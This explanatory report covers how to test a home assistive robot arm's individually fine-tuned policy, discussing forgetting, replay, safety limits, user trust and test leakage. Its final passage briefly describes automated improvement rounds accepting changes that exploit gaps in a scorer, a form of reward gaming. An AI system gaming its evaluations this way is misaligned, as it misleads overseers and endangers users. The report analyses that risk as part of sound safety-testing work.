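# Validating a home robot's individually fine-tuned policy before it acts near its user again

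## What happens when a home robot's policy is retrained for one person?

An assistive robot arm is a motorized arm, mounted on a wheelchair or standing on a table, that helps a person with little use of their hands eat, drink and reach everyday objects. Users of commercial arms mostly steer with a joystick, one axis at a time, and must change modes to turn the wrist and again to close the gripper. Researchers want a learned program to do much of that steering, so that the user can ask for the cup and the program works out the motion. Engineers can then train the program further on recordings from one person's home. The result is a new controller that has no track record and will soon be moving the arm near that person's face.

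A robot's policy is the learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into motions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks pretrained on images, text and robot data that follow instructions given in words. In a lightly simplified version of the notation in *FoveaVLA* (2026), a VLA is a function π(A | o, ℓ; θ), where o is the current camera images and joint readings, ℓ is the instruction, A is a "chunk" of upcoming actions, and θ is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) controls a chess-playing arm. It takes in two camera views, six joint positions, the instruction and the current stage of the task, and puts out 50 joint targets at a rate of 15 per second. The arm carries out 10 of them, about two-thirds of a second of motion, before the policy plans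 again.

### What fine-tuning changes, and why anyone does it

Fine-tuning trains an existing policy further on a small, specific set of data, here from one user and home, and can change most of the policy's weights. The chess project started from π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and retrained 2.7 billion of its 4.1 billion weights, freezing only the part that encodes images. In *Splat2Act*, Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues (2026) froze the same part and retrained the rest to make a mobile robot pick up particular objects in particular rooms.

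Their training blends a demonstrated action chunk a with random noise ε to get x = t·a + (1 − t)·ε, with t between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights θ to shrink ‖v(x, o, t; θ) − (a − ε)‖², the squared gap between the network's output v and the direction from the noise to the demonstrated motion. Training measures this error only on demonstrations in the training set. If they all involve a cup, nothing penalizes the policy for getting worse at opening a fridge, even though both skills use the same weights. Networks can lose earlier skills this way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

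The reason to risk retraining is that general-purpose policies do poorly in unfamiliar places. π0.5 picked up nothing in the two scanned campus rooms that Ye and colleagues used as test sites, mainly because it had not been trained on their robot. After fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations from one of the rooms, the best version succeeded in 62.5% of simulated attempts there. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a public benchmark in which π0.5 succeeded in about 47% of trials without tuning, a poor rate for a home robot.

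Disabled users also differ from one another far more than a factory's workstations do. For *FEAST*, a study of a mealtime robot, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and sorted their requests into 46 types. One person wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until just before it reached the head. Another had a tracheostomy and had to eat slowly. Two users later tested the robot at home. One leans forward to take a bite, while the other has very little neck movement and needs the food placed inside the mouth. Table heights and cups varied from meal to meal, and one interviewee pointed out that the robot would need updating as the disease progressed.

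A robot can sometimes be adapted to one person without retraining. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a way to direct a policy to the user's own object without training on that object. Song and colleagues leave the VLA's weights unchanged and ask the user to take over with a joystick at the moment of grasping, partly because they worry that fine-tuning narrows a broad policy. But highlighting a cup does not teach the robot a new grip, and a joystick is little help to someone who can barely use one. Fine-tuning is still the obvious way to adapt grip, posture and pace.

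Retraining can also make a policy worse. One of the policies in *Splat2Act*, already trained broadly in an office, succeeded in 40% of attempts there. Further training on the user's objects in that office raised the figure to 62.5%. The same kind of training on the same objects, but in a conference room, cut it to 15%.

### One update, from recording to first motion

This report uses one invented example throughout. A woman with a high spinal cord injury has an arm mounted on her wheelchair. She can speak and turn her head, but she cannot lift her arms or shift her body. One VLA policy runs ten skills: handing her a drink, opening the fridge, scratching her cheek, feeding her with a spoon, wiping her mouth, pulling up a blanket, picking up dropped objects, switching on a lamp, moving the blinds and putting rubbish in the bin. (Several of these come from *Independence in the Home* (2023),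 in which a man with quadriplegia spent a week steering a robot that scratched an itch, fed him and handled a blanket.) Then her family buys a taller cup with a lid, and the gripper keeps tipping it.

Over the next few weeks, whenever the arm fumbles the new cup, her caregiver takes over with a joystick and finishes the task. *OopsieRecover* (2026) calls this a correction, meaning that the robot acts until a person takes over and demonstrates the preferred way to continue. The caregiver makes 40 corrections in all. Researchers usually work with more data, and cleaner data. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) collected 100 demonstrations for each of three skills, discarded those that failed a quality check and trimmed the idle stretches. In the invented home, nobody checks or trims the corrections by hand, so one made in a hurry goes into the training set unless software catches it.

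The policy is then retrained, probably outside the home. *Imagining Recovery* describes retraining all of π0.5's weights on an NVIDIA H200, a data-center processor, and using the workstation's smaller graphics cards only to run the finished policy. A robot arm in a home has at best a laptop for computing. Smaller VLAs might be trained locally, but training a model of π0.5's size would most likely mean sending the recordings, which are video of the inside of someone's home, to a server.

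Retraining produces a candidate, the new version proposed to replace the incumbent, which is the version now in service. At two bytes per weight, a candidate based on π0.5 is a file of about eight gigabytes, and nobody can tell by reading it what the arm will do. Its fine-tuned weights also have no preset ranges to be checked against, unlike the settings of Jenamani and colleagues' mealtime robot. When a user asks that robot to change its behavior, a language model edits named settings, such as a speed of low, medium or high, and software checks each new value against a range that the developers chose in advance.

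An engineer would normally step in at this point. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), who tests humanoid robots at Figure AI and writes in a personal capacity, describes the checks involved. For policies that only imitate recordings, Kolhar recommends structured test suites, trials on the real hardware and deliberate attempts to push the robot beyond its training data. If a robot learns from corrections, every update also needs a check that the correction went in "safely and accurately". Kolhar also recommends logging, tagging and reviewing every human intervention. In the invented home, the manufacturer's server may run some automatic tests, but no engineer has access to the cup, the kitchen or the user.

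The user may barely notice the installation. The robot may download the file overnight and restart, or it may download nothing. The robot in *Splat2Act* streamed its camera images to a remote server and received actions back, so an operator with that setup can swap policies without touching a device in the home. The next morning the woman asks for her drink, and the candidate policy moves the arm toward her mouth for the first time.

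*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports a user study on learning from corrections in which participants watched the robot in simulation rather than in person, because some of the methods being compared produced erratic arm motions.

### Who is in the room

Without the engineer, the people who may be in the home are the user, family members, a paid caregiver and, on some days, a visiting occupational therapist. Sometimes the user is alone. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) notes that people with motor impairments want more privacy and more time alone. A robot arm that works only while someone else is watching doesn't provide either.

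An occupational therapist is a health professional who works out which everyday activities a person can do and wants to do, and which technique, equipment or change to the home would help. Therapists already take part in robot studies. During the tests in *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), the leading occupational therapist at a residential facility in Virginia supervised feeding sessions for the residents' safety. Jenamani and colleagues had a therapist invent ten realistic scenarios and adapt the robot to each, with two interventions from the experimenters. This expertise in people and tasks does not prepare a therapist to judge a file of policy weights.

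Real deployments in homes are few, and they have had far more experts present than the invented one. The best documented is in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues. They took a Kinova JACO arm with a fork to the home of Jonathan Ko, a co-author who has quadriplegia, and he ate ten meals with it over five days in 2024. Before each meal, one researcher set up the robot and had it pick up test bites while another cut the food. They brought the robot to Ko only after these checks, and placed an emergency stop nearby. During the meal, one researcher watched the software and one or two more took notes. An occupational therapist, who had helped set the goals beforehand, judged that with the robot Ko moved from "dependent" at meals to needing only a caregiver on standby.

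With those test bites, an engineer did a small validation at every meal before the robot came near its user. This was needed because transport had damaged a screw hole in the camera's housing, which shifted the camera enough to put the fork off-center. Some lighting also interfered with the face detector so badly that Ko did not want the arm approaching on its own.

Jenamani and colleagues ran their mealtime robot for five days in January 2025, in the homes of two users who were also co-authors. Over six meals, the experimenters stepped in 18 times, mostly for mundane reasons such as a damaged marker on the mug handle or a network fault that blocked commands. For each new setting, the experimenters entered the table height and the user's head position, which the robot's safety checks relied on. Both the user and an experimenter had a stop button.

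Neither robot ran a VLA retrained for its user. The closest was a small learning component in Ko's robot that used experience to choose among seven fixed ways of picking up food. We can therefore learn a good deal from these deployments about homes and how much researchers do behind the scenes, but almost nothing about how a fine-tuned candidate behaves there. A few earlier trials aimed at independence. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a 2017 trial in which a team observed whether a user could manage six sessions at home without help from experimenters or caregivers. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports that repeat use at home was still uncommon in 2026 and that much of the research took place in laboratories, where failures do less harm.

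### A user who cannot get away

Failures do less harm in a laboratory partly because the people there can step back. If the person near the arm can lean away or press a stop button, a tester needs to show that bad motions are uncommon and slow enough to escape. The tester needs much more evidence if the person can do neither, because before the first bad motion happens, the tester has to show that such motions are rare enough to accept.

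A good stop function partly makes up for a user's inability to intervene physically. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted arm, built for users who often cannot physically intervene, with a voice stop command that works without a network connection. The command stopped the arm in all 20 tests, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds after the word ended. The testers were lab members, and a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review. Users are also least able to speak when the arm is closest to them. In the campus study by Nanavati and colleagues, participants who relied on voice control or a mouth joystick could not use it while chewing or talking. One user in the *FEAST* study could not see the control screen while a wiper was at their mouth.

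Most arms also have a safety layer, separate from the policy, that limits force and speed. It reacts to a hard push, but it has no information about what the user wanted, so it may allow a slow, light touch that lands an inch off target, such as on the user's eye instead of their cheek.

A success rate is also not enough to show that a policy is safe, because it counts every failure equally. The arm in *VoiceGuard* completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps, which meant the user had to try again. Spilling a hot drink into the lap of someone who cannot move, and who may not feel the burn, would also count as one failure.

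### One home, one robot

A manufacturer with a thousand identical robots can test a new version on one of its own machines, then on a few customers', and count the failures before updating the rest. A policy trained on 40 corrections from one kitchen can't be tested in stages this way, because there is no second robot in an identical home, and results from another place are a weak substitute. In *Splat2Act*, a policy that scored 62.5% in its own office scored 33% and 22% on two tables in an unfamiliar laboratory. A candidate policy may also do poorly on the manufacturer's bench but well at home, or the reverse.

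At least some of the testing has to use the user's own rooms and hours. In the campus study by Nanavati and colleagues, the typical bite took between one minute and nearly two and a half, depending on the participant. At that pace, ten attempts at each of the ten skills in the invented home would take between an hour and forty minutes and four hours, and the cheek scratch would have to be tested on the user's own cheek. The tests would have to start again with the next new cup. Ko had little time for this, with mornings taken up by care, the daytime by work, and every other day spent in bed. Ko also expected caregivers to do the feeding themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and thought that would be reasonable.

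## What can an update break besides the skill it was meant to improve?

An update trained on 40 corrections with a tall cup can leave the robot unable to switch on the lamp. The robot can also still switch on the lamp but press harder on the switch, which a count of successes would not reveal. Even an update that makes the robot better overall can cause trouble if the robot fails in situations where the user had come to rely on it.

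### How a network loses a skill

Retraining a robot only on recordings of one task, such as handling a cup, can gradually break another, such as reaching for a lamp. This is called catastrophic forgetting. During retraining, software repeatedly measures the policy's error on a small batch of cup recordings and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Many of those weights also affect the reach toward the lamp. Because the batches contain no lamp recordings, the software doesn't detect or correct errors in that motion, and after a few thousand adjustments it may no longer work.

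*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the damage to old skills with a standard approximation. If training changes the weights by Δ, the error on the old skills rises by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive those skills are to each weight. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the damage, but a change confined to weights that the old skills barely depend on causes almost none. The paper also estimates how strongly training on a new task disturbs the sensitive weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.02 for a large VLA and 0.16 for a small policy with 12 million weights, which helps explain why large networks can forget less.

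Researchers measure forgetting with a quantity called backward transfer. They train a policy on several tasks in turn and, after each one, test it again on all the earlier ones. If c(j,k) is the score on task j after training on task k, then backward transfer after task k is

BWT(k) = [1/(k − 1)] · Σ [c(j,k) − c(j,j)], summed over j = 1, …, k − 1.

Backward transfer is the average, over old tasks, of each task's score now minus its score just after the robot learned it. A negative average means forgetting, and a positive one means later training helped earlier tasks. Suppose the lamp skill falls from 90 to 40 after the cup update while the fridge skill rises from 80 to 90. Backward transfer is then (−50 + 10)/2 = −20, which hides the lamp skill's 50-point drop. For one user, the change in each skill matters more than the average.

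### Ten tasks on a real robot

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in π0.5 on physical arms. They recorded 500 demonstrations for each of five one-armed tasks (stacking bowls, hanging a cup on a rack, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box) and 300 for each of five two-armed tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. They then retrained all of the policy's weights on one task after another, with 4,000 steps per task. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with partial credit for stages such as grasping the cup.

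With plain fine-tuning, the average score at the end of the one-armed sequence was 31.4 and backward transfer was −81.0, so the first four tasks must have averaged about 99 just after the robot learned them and 18 at the end. Cup hanging ended at 0, which means the arm no longer earned even the first point, given for finding and grasping the cup. Results on the two-armed tasks were little better, with an average of 38.3 and backward transfer of −68.6.

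Experience replay prevented nearly all of this. It keeps some demonstrations of old tasks in a buffer and mixes them into training on the new one. Zhu and colleagues drew about one training batch in five from the buffer, and the one-armed tasks ended with an average of 97.2 and backward transfer of +1.5. Training on all five tasks at once for the same total number of steps did worse, with an average of 82.6 and a score of 33.3 on button pressing.

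The replay buffer can be small. Backward transfer was +1.50 when the buffer had room for about 100 demonstrations across all the old one-armed tasks, and +0.25 when it had room for about ten. At the smallest setting, equivalent to one demonstration per old task, it fell to −8.95, still far better than no replay. How often training draws on the buffer matters more. Backward transfer was −21.1 when 5% of batches came from the buffer, −8.75 at 10% and +1.50 at 20%. At 50%, it rose to +8.68, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

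These settings do not automatically carry over to a different mix of skills. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks in a sequence of ten, with 20% replay, the two-armed skills degraded severely each time the robot learned a one-armed task. They had to raise replay to 30% and draw two two-armed demonstrations for every one-armed one, which brought average backward transfer to −2.7. A manufacturer that has tuned replay for one household's skills would therefore need to check it again for another's.

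### Why a simulation study found almost no forgetting

In an apparently opposite result, Hu and colleagues trained large VLAs on simulated tasks in sequence, without replay, and the policies lost less than 2 percentage points of success on earlier tasks. The result held when they changed the camera position, the lighting or the robot's location between tasks, and forgetting stayed low over a sequence of 30 tasks.

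The main difference is the training signal. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the policy attempts a task and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. The real-robot study fine-tuned on demonstrations, which makes the recorded actions more likely. Both methods adjust the weights along the gradient of log π(a|s), the log-probability of action a in situation s. With demonstrations, a comes from the recording, even if the old policy would almost never have produced it, so training may have to move the weights a long way. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself produces a, so its behavior shifts gradually from what it already does.

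When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation on the same simulated tasks, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points, close to the loss on the real robot. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) also worked in simulation in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Their two VLAs lost almost nothing with replay but between 56 and 76 points without it. Although two of the papers have reassuring titles, all three groups found that imitating new demonstrations alone badly damages old skills.

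Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to limit forgetting either. Hu and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W₀ + BA. When they retrained all the weights instead, forgetting rose to 40.9 points. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, also describe forgetting as a central way reinforcement learning can fail when it follows earlier training.

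Zhu and colleagues give other reasons to distrust low forgetting in simulation. The standard simulated tasks resemble one another more than folding a towel resembles pushing a box. Pretraining data often include those tasks, so a policy may be reusing skills it had already memorized. Some studies also scale the robot's actions using statistics from the whole sequence, including tasks the policy hasn't learned yet. The overlap with pretraining data may well matter, since Hu and colleagues' policy already succeeded in 56% to 83% of attempts, depending on the task set, before the sequence began. But task variety can't be the main explanation, because imitation caused massive forgetting on the simulated tasks too.

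The caregiver's 40 corrections are recordings to imitate, so the real-robot result is the closer guide for the invented home. The home's update is much smaller than any in that study, since it adjusts one existing skill and uses 40 recordings instead of 300 or 500. It may therefore do less damage, but none of these studies measured an update that small, and damage can build up over repeated updates as the family buys more cups. Reinforcement learning on the real arm is impractical. Hu and colleagues used about 50,000 practice attempts, which at a minute each would keep an arm moving nonstop for five weeks, with frequent failures. A manufacturer could run that many only in simulation.

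Replay is more practical, but the manufacturer would have to keep at least a few demonstrations of every skill, including any learned in this home, and so store video from inside the home for longer. Whole demonstrations probably work better than scattered time steps. Liu and colleagues found that the policy forgot almost everything when they kept only ten time steps per task, whereas one full demonstration per task preserved most of the skill in the real-robot study.

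A forgotten skill may also take little retraining to restore. In Liu and colleagues' tests, π0 regained its best performance on a forgotten task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. That helps if someone notices the loss and still has the recordings, but until the robot is retrained, the user may be unable to do something they rely on it for, such as turning on a lamp.

### What a success rate hides

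An update can make a policy more dangerous even if the policy keeps every skill. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs of 24 VLAs against eight kinds of safety limit, including a contact force of 200 newtons, a 15-degree tilt of a carried object and a 5-millimeter shift of an object the robot should have left alone. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop trials, yet each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of trials. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one limit.

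Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7 beat the older OpenVLA-7B by 24.8 percentage points on tabletop success, but it stayed within the safety limits in only 72.0% of trials, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. A tester who compared only success rates would have approved the replacement. Fan and colleagues deliberately raised π0.5's safety rate on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8% by training it to favor runs that met the limits. Training that ignores the limits could lower the safety rate, and a tester could not detect the drop from the success rate alone.

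These limits would need to change for a home, because the simulated scenes contain no people. The 200-newton force limit is about the weight of 20 kilograms, far too much for a spoon at someone's lips. Fan and colleagues' method of grading violations is easier to reuse. They score each trial's severity from 0, at the limit, to 1, usually at twice the limit. A 300-newton push against the 200-newton limit scores 0.5. A tester can then catch a candidate that breaks a limit as often as the incumbent but by a wider margin.

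A candidate may also complete a task by a new route that is unsafe. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks in which the obvious way to succeed is unsafe. In one, the robot must move a coffee can to a plate while a bottle rests on top of the can. If the robot just takes the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary test still records a success. In another, the robot must move a dumbbell past a pair of glasses with enough clearance. Our invented user faces a similar problem if the retrained arm carries the tall cup over her face instead of around it.

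Luo and colleagues also keep the simulation running for five seconds after each success, with the robot held still, to catch delayed failures such as a bottle wobbling off the edge of a shelf. They divide successes into safe and unsafe ones, and warn against judging a policy by its violation rate alone, since a policy that rarely reaches the dangerous part of a task will break few rules. For example, a candidate that has forgotten how to pick up a spoon would record no violations for poking someone with it.

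In the 2025 study *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, human annotators graded how well robots carried out their tasks. They rated many of π0's successful runs as low quality, and policies with similar success rates could differ widely in quality.

An update can make the robot's arm travel farther before it stops. If the caregiver made the corrections in a hurry, the updated policy may learn to move faster. Xiao and Cossovich's voice stop has a 210-millisecond delay, during which an arm moving at 10 centimeters per second travels about 2 centimeters and one moving at 25 travels about 5. The extra 3 centimeters could be enough to touch the user's cheek. The policy may also end its own motion later than before. A spoon that goes a centimeter deeper into the mouth still delivers the food, so the trial counts as a success.

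An update can also make the robot move incorrectly because of a mismatch outside the policy's weights. Before training, software usually rescales each joint's actions to a standard range using statistics from the training data, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles that Zhu and colleagues used. When the robot runs, software needs the same statistics to convert the policy's output back into joint motion. Suppose the cup corrections move the wrist only between −10 and 10 degrees, and training maps that range onto −1 to 1. An output of 0.5 then means 5 degrees. If the robot still uses the incumbent's range of −40 to 40 degrees, the same output moves the wrist to 20 degrees.

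Zhu and colleagues tested this mismatch by training on each task with its own statistics and then running every task with the first task's. They compared this with using each task's own statistics in both training and use, and with using the first task's statistics throughout. The last approach worked best, provided that the first task's statistics covered a wide enough range of motion. A taller cup may need a higher reach than the old range allows, so the manufacturer has to check that the range covers the new task as well as freeze it.

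An update can also cause failures outside the policy. A changed skill may leave an object in the wrong place for the next skill in a chain, or the orchestrator, the higher-level program that calls the policy, may still rely on notes about the old version.

### When a better robot makes the pair worse

Users learn where their robot is reliable. In the invented home, the woman knows that the incumbent tips the tall cup but always gets the spoon to her mouth, so she asks her caregiver to stay when she drinks but not when she eats. The candidate handles the cup perfectly but sometimes misjudges the spoon. It may fail less often overall, but its failures happen while she is eating, when nobody is there to help.

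Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem with an online game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Paid workers decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also give up any gain on a box in exchange for a guaranteed correct answer. Always accepting Marvin's advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers made money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

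Halfway through the 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, the update introduced no new errors (for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares), and the workers earned more. In another group, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right. Those workers did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn again which boxes Marvin got wrong.

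Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Ordinary retraining can result in low compatibility. When they retrained a simple model for predicting hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its accuracy measure improved from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility was only 0.40. To increase compatibility, they train on L + λD, where L is the usual error and D counts the error again on cases the old version got right. A larger λ increases compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

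They also define a weaker condition, local compatibility, under which an update must introduce no new errors in the cases where a particular user trusts the system. Developers with many users can rarely track what each of them trusts. When a robot has one user, someone can ask her which tasks she does without her caregiver nearby, and test those hardest. She also has more at stake than the workers, who could always take the certain answer, because she can't take over from the arm in the middle of a bite.

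Later experiments suggest that users may not notice a change on their own. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had 252 people search for matches to historical portraits using one of two face-recognition models, and switched the models at random between rounds. Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about as well as guessing, even though the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one returned 20. A robot arm's motion is more visible than a ranking of photographs, so a user might well notice the arm taking a new path past her face, but she is less likely to notice a slightly looser grip.

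Showing people the update helps only if the demonstration is well chosen. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct a simulated agent that collected colored balls on a grid, and then to choose between its old and new versions. Among participants who received every update automatically, the updates improved the agent in 74% of cases on the board they had corrected, but in only 65% across a wider set of boards. When an update made the agent worse overall, participants chose correctly 42.0% of the time if they watched both versions on the corrected board, and 72.7% of the time if they watched a board where the two versions' scores differed most. Watching the robot pour from the new cup is like watching the corrected board, so the user would learn little from it about the spoon.

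Users can relearn a system's weak spots, but slowly. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people adapted to an AI's confidence signals over 50 trials with feedback. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), users saw an AI give confidently wrong answers. Their judgment of when to believe it began to recover about 25 examples later, but they still bet less on its answers and earned less as a result. If a home robot served five drinks a day, 50 trials would take ten days, and the user would learn partly from spills.

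The table pairs each kind of breakage with a test that could reveal it.

| Kind of breakage | Example in the invented home | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten skill | The arm no longer finds the lamp switch | Run each old skill on both versions and compare skill by skill, without averaging |
| More force or speed at equal success | The arm wipes her mouth as reliably but presses harder | Record peak force, speed and tilt in every trial, and how far each exceeds its limit |
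| Changed path | The cup passes over her face instead of around it | Start both versions from the same position and compare their paths and closest distance to her head |
| Unsafe end state | The arm leaves the cup at the edge of the tray | Keep observing for several seconds after each success |
| Later stopping | The spoon goes a centimeter deeper, or the arm travels farther after "stop" | Measure where each motion ends, and give the stop command at set points using a dummy |
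| Mismatched action statistics | The wrist turns 20 degrees instead of 5 | Feed recorded camera images to the candidate and compare its joint commands, in degrees, with the recorded motion before the arm moves |
| New errors where the user trusts the robot | Feeding now fails when she is alone | List the tasks she does unaccompanied and count cases that the incumbent gets right and the candidate gets wrong |

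## Which old skills should be retested, and who runs the tests?

After the cup update, someone should retest all ten of the robot's skills, including the nine that nobody meant to change. Software engineers can often skip tests after a change by tracing which code it touched, but a retrained policy runs on the same code as before, so tracing can't show which skills changed. A robot can now do some of the retesting alone overnight, but tests with liquids, food or the user's face still need a person in the room.

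### Why engineers can't trace the change

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that what used to work still works. A large program can have thousands of tests, so engineers try to run only the relevant ones. If a programmer edits the file that formats dates in a calendar app, a tool such as Ekstazi finds the tests that depend on that file and runs only those. Engineers call this regression test selection, and call a method safe if it never skips a test that would reveal a fault.

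Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, tried this kind of tool on simulated robot skills after retraining the networks behind them. The tool compared the old and new program code, found no difference and selected no tests. It would therefore have accepted all 48 updates untested, including 24 that the study counted as regressions. When the tool compared weight files instead, every updated file was different, so it selected every test. It would also select every test for the invented home's policy, because one weight file runs all ten skills.

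Measurements from training can't replace the tests either. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenVLA for an industrial arm. Training error fell to zero and accuracy on the recorded actions reached 100%. But on example inputs already used to check the original model, the fine-tuned model's outputs differed markedly from the original's and depended little on the camera image. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) compared several policies' errors on recordings kept out of training with their success on a real arm, and found that the policy with the largest error was among the most successful.

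### What the suite should contain

The test suite for the invented home should cover the new cup, the old cups and the nine skills that the update did not target. Even the new cup needs testing, because too much training on a task can make a policy worse at it, as happened in the simulated tests in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025).

Each test needs a fixed starting layout that specifies where the wheelchair and objects are, how high the table is and which lights are on. If both versions of the policy start from the same layouts, an easier cup position can't explain a difference in their results. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026) used six, ten and five layouts for three tasks on a humanoid robot, and reused them for every model it compared. In a home, a caregiver could rebuild a layout fairly closely using tape on the floor and a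 photograph of the table.

Testing only in familiar layouts would make a brittle policy look good. In the fine-tuning study above, success on the new task fell sharply when the researchers moved objects, added distracting ones or changed the background. Each skill therefore needs a test in at least one layout unlike any in the training recordings, such as a spoon on the other side of the bowl with a newspaper underneath.

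The suite also has to measure harm separately from success. Fan and colleagues found that more successful policies were not reliably safer in their tests, and *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports the same across other benchmarks that check safety separately. For this user, the main harm measures are contact force, the arm's distance from her face and the time it takes to stop. Luo and colleagues point out that a plain count of collisions is inadequate because handling objects requires contact. Half of this robot's skills involve touching the user or bringing something to her mouth.

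The limits on these measures should not be based on the incumbent's behavior, because a rough incumbent would make them too lenient. Fan and colleagues take theirs from safety standards, hardware ratings and earlier benchmarks. They also drop any limit that a task requires the robot to break, such as the tilt limit when it slides a bottle into a wine rack. But they drop it for the whole attempt, which can hide a violation in another part of the task. A cup has to stay upright on the way to the user's lips and tilt once it gets there, so the home suite should apply the tilt limit only on the way.

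Harm is harder to measure in a home than in simulation. The checks in *SafeManip* (2026) use exact object positions and lists of contacts from the simulator, and a real robot would have to get these from its sensors. A home arm can estimate force from its motors or a wrist sensor, and distance to the face from a depth camera. But the gripper may block the camera's view as it reaches her mouth, when the distance matters most.

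Some trials should test whether the robot does nothing when it should. The caregiver can ask for a drink when there is no cup on the table, or for a spoonful when a dummy's head is turned away. Other trials should interrupt a task halfway. Chen and colleagues found that after a grasp slipped, π0.5 often continued the motion with an empty hand. In the invented home, this could send an empty gripper toward the user's mouth. A tester can check for this by taking the cup away just before the gripper closes.

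The suite should include stop-command tests even though the safety layer has not changed, because the arm travels farther before stopping if the candidate policy moves it faster. Testers should include stops during the fastest part of each motion and record whether the sudden stop spills the cup. The arm should then stay still until someone restarts it.

A mistake while feeding the user matters more than missing the bin. The table therefore gives a weight of 3 to skills that could hurt or cover the user's face, and 1 to the rest. The user can raise the weight of anything she does alone, such as switching on the lamp in the evening.

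| Skill | What to record besides success | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Handing her a drink | Tilt on the way, spills, force at the lips | 3 |
| Feeding with a spoon | Depth in the mouth, force on lips and teeth | 3 |
| Wiping her mouth | Peak force, length of contact | 3 |
| Scratching her cheek | Distance from the eye, peak force | 3 |
| Pulling up a blanket | Distance of the blanket's edge from her face, pull on tubes or limbs | 3 |
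| Switching on a lamp | Force on the switch, movement of the lamp | 1 |
| Opening the fridge | Force on the handle, objects knocked over | 1 |
| Picking up dropped objects | Distance between the arm and her legs | 1 |
| Moving the blinds | Pull on the cord | 1 |
| Putting rubbish in the bin | Objects dropped on the way | 1 |

The weights are for deciding how many trials each skill gets and how large a drop to tolerate in it. They should not be used to average the results, because an average could again hide a drop in one skill. With 100 trials, each skill of weight 3 would get 15 and each skill of weight 1 would get five, although even 15 trials can reveal only a large drop.

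### How test trials leak into training

A test is held out if it played no part in producing the candidate. Its trials can't appear in the training data, and nobody can have used its results to choose between versions. Otherwise, the policy may do well only because it was trained or selected on that test.

Robot developers have a good reason to break this rule. Real trials take a lot of time and work, and a failed one shows what the policy needs to practice. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the robot attempted each task 100 times per cycle. Those attempts were used to measure the policy's success rate and then, with automatic labels for good and bad stretches of motion, to train the next version, which started from the same layouts. After two cycles, success at passing a plate from one hand to the other had risen from 53% to 96%. The comparison between models was fair because they all had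 the same layouts and number of attempts. But the 96% applies to five layouts on which the policy had practiced, so it is only weak evidence of how the policy would perform on other layouts.

Scorers can change along with the policy. The system in *REVOLVE* (2026) uses 100 real attempts from each round in the next round of training. It also updates its automatic scorer using the attempts on which the scorer and a person disagreed. If a scorer like this also produces the reported success rate, the rate could rise because the robot improved or because the scoring changed.

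A manufacturer can also contaminate a suite without training on it, for example by running it on ten candidate policies and installing the one with the highest score. Some of that score is luck, so the robot will probably do worse in daily use. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), which draws on 123 rounds of automated skill development, warns that this kind of error compounds. If the scorer misses a kind of failure, each round can accept a change that exploits the gap, and the next round builds on that change.

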